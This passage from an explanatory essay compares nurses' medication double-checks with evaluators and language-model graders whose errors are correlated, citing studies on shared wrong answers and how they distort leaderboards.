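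The wider evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One was a randomised trial in which researchers planted errors in a simulated task. Of the nurses working alone, 91% missed a wrong dose, compared with 67% of those working with a second checker. For a wrong drug, the figures were 46% and zero. The two groups handled different medicines, so some of the difference may come from nurses taking more care with one of them. Still, the trial suggests that a second person can help catch an obvious error but can often miss a subtle one.

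*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes checks under much greater time pressure. Observers recorded 29 errors that a double check could have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake.

Nurses have practical reasons for making primed checks. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews, nurses cited a lack of people and time. One saw no point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles, including interruptions and having no second nurse available. They recommend requiring independent checks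 mainly for higher-risk cases, and giving staff the time and space to do them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices takes a similar position in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It accepts that good studies are lacking but doesn't see this as a reason to abandon the checks.

Evaluators also often make primed checks, in which the checker has already seen an answer. The three developers who reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task had the original repair in front of them. A manager who reads "accuracy 0.30" and finds it plausible is much like a second nurse who has already seen the first nurse's answer. An independent check is easier to arrange for an evaluation than on a busy ward, because no patient is waiting for a dose. A second person can grade a sample of the transcripts without seeing the original marks, then compare the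 results.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers, search transcripts and audit test sets. A second model is cheap to run and isn't affected by fatigue, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

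Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared weakness. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so people would also agree more than a third of the time. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, probably in part because weaker models had an equal vote. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone don't show which one.

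*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with about 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The comparison is approximate because the human figures come from other research, and because forecasters who all say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors whatever happens.

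These correlations can distort a leaderboard when one model's answers serve as the reference for grading others. Suppose the grading model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right and fails all 20 questions that the grading model fails. If it gives the same wrong answer as the grading model on 12 of those 20, it scores 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 10 of the 20 that the grading model fails. It loses 10 points because those correct answers don't match the reference, but gains 6 if it repeats the grading model's mistake on 6 of the other 10. It then scores 86, so the measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of the real 30.

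Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer that uses last year's model to grade this year's may therefore underestimate its progress. The risk is greatest when the grading model must rely on its own knowledge, and smaller when it has a sound reference answer or can run a test.

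Shared mistakes do less damage when models search for faults and a person makes the final decision. In Tu and colleagues' audit of BIXBench, pooling five models' findings caught nearly twice as many faults as requiring three models to agree. A finding from only one model is still useful because a person can check it against the files. When a model assigns grades, nothing flags its mistakes for a person to check. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the grader's error rate separately for each model it grades, using answers known to be correct or incorrect.
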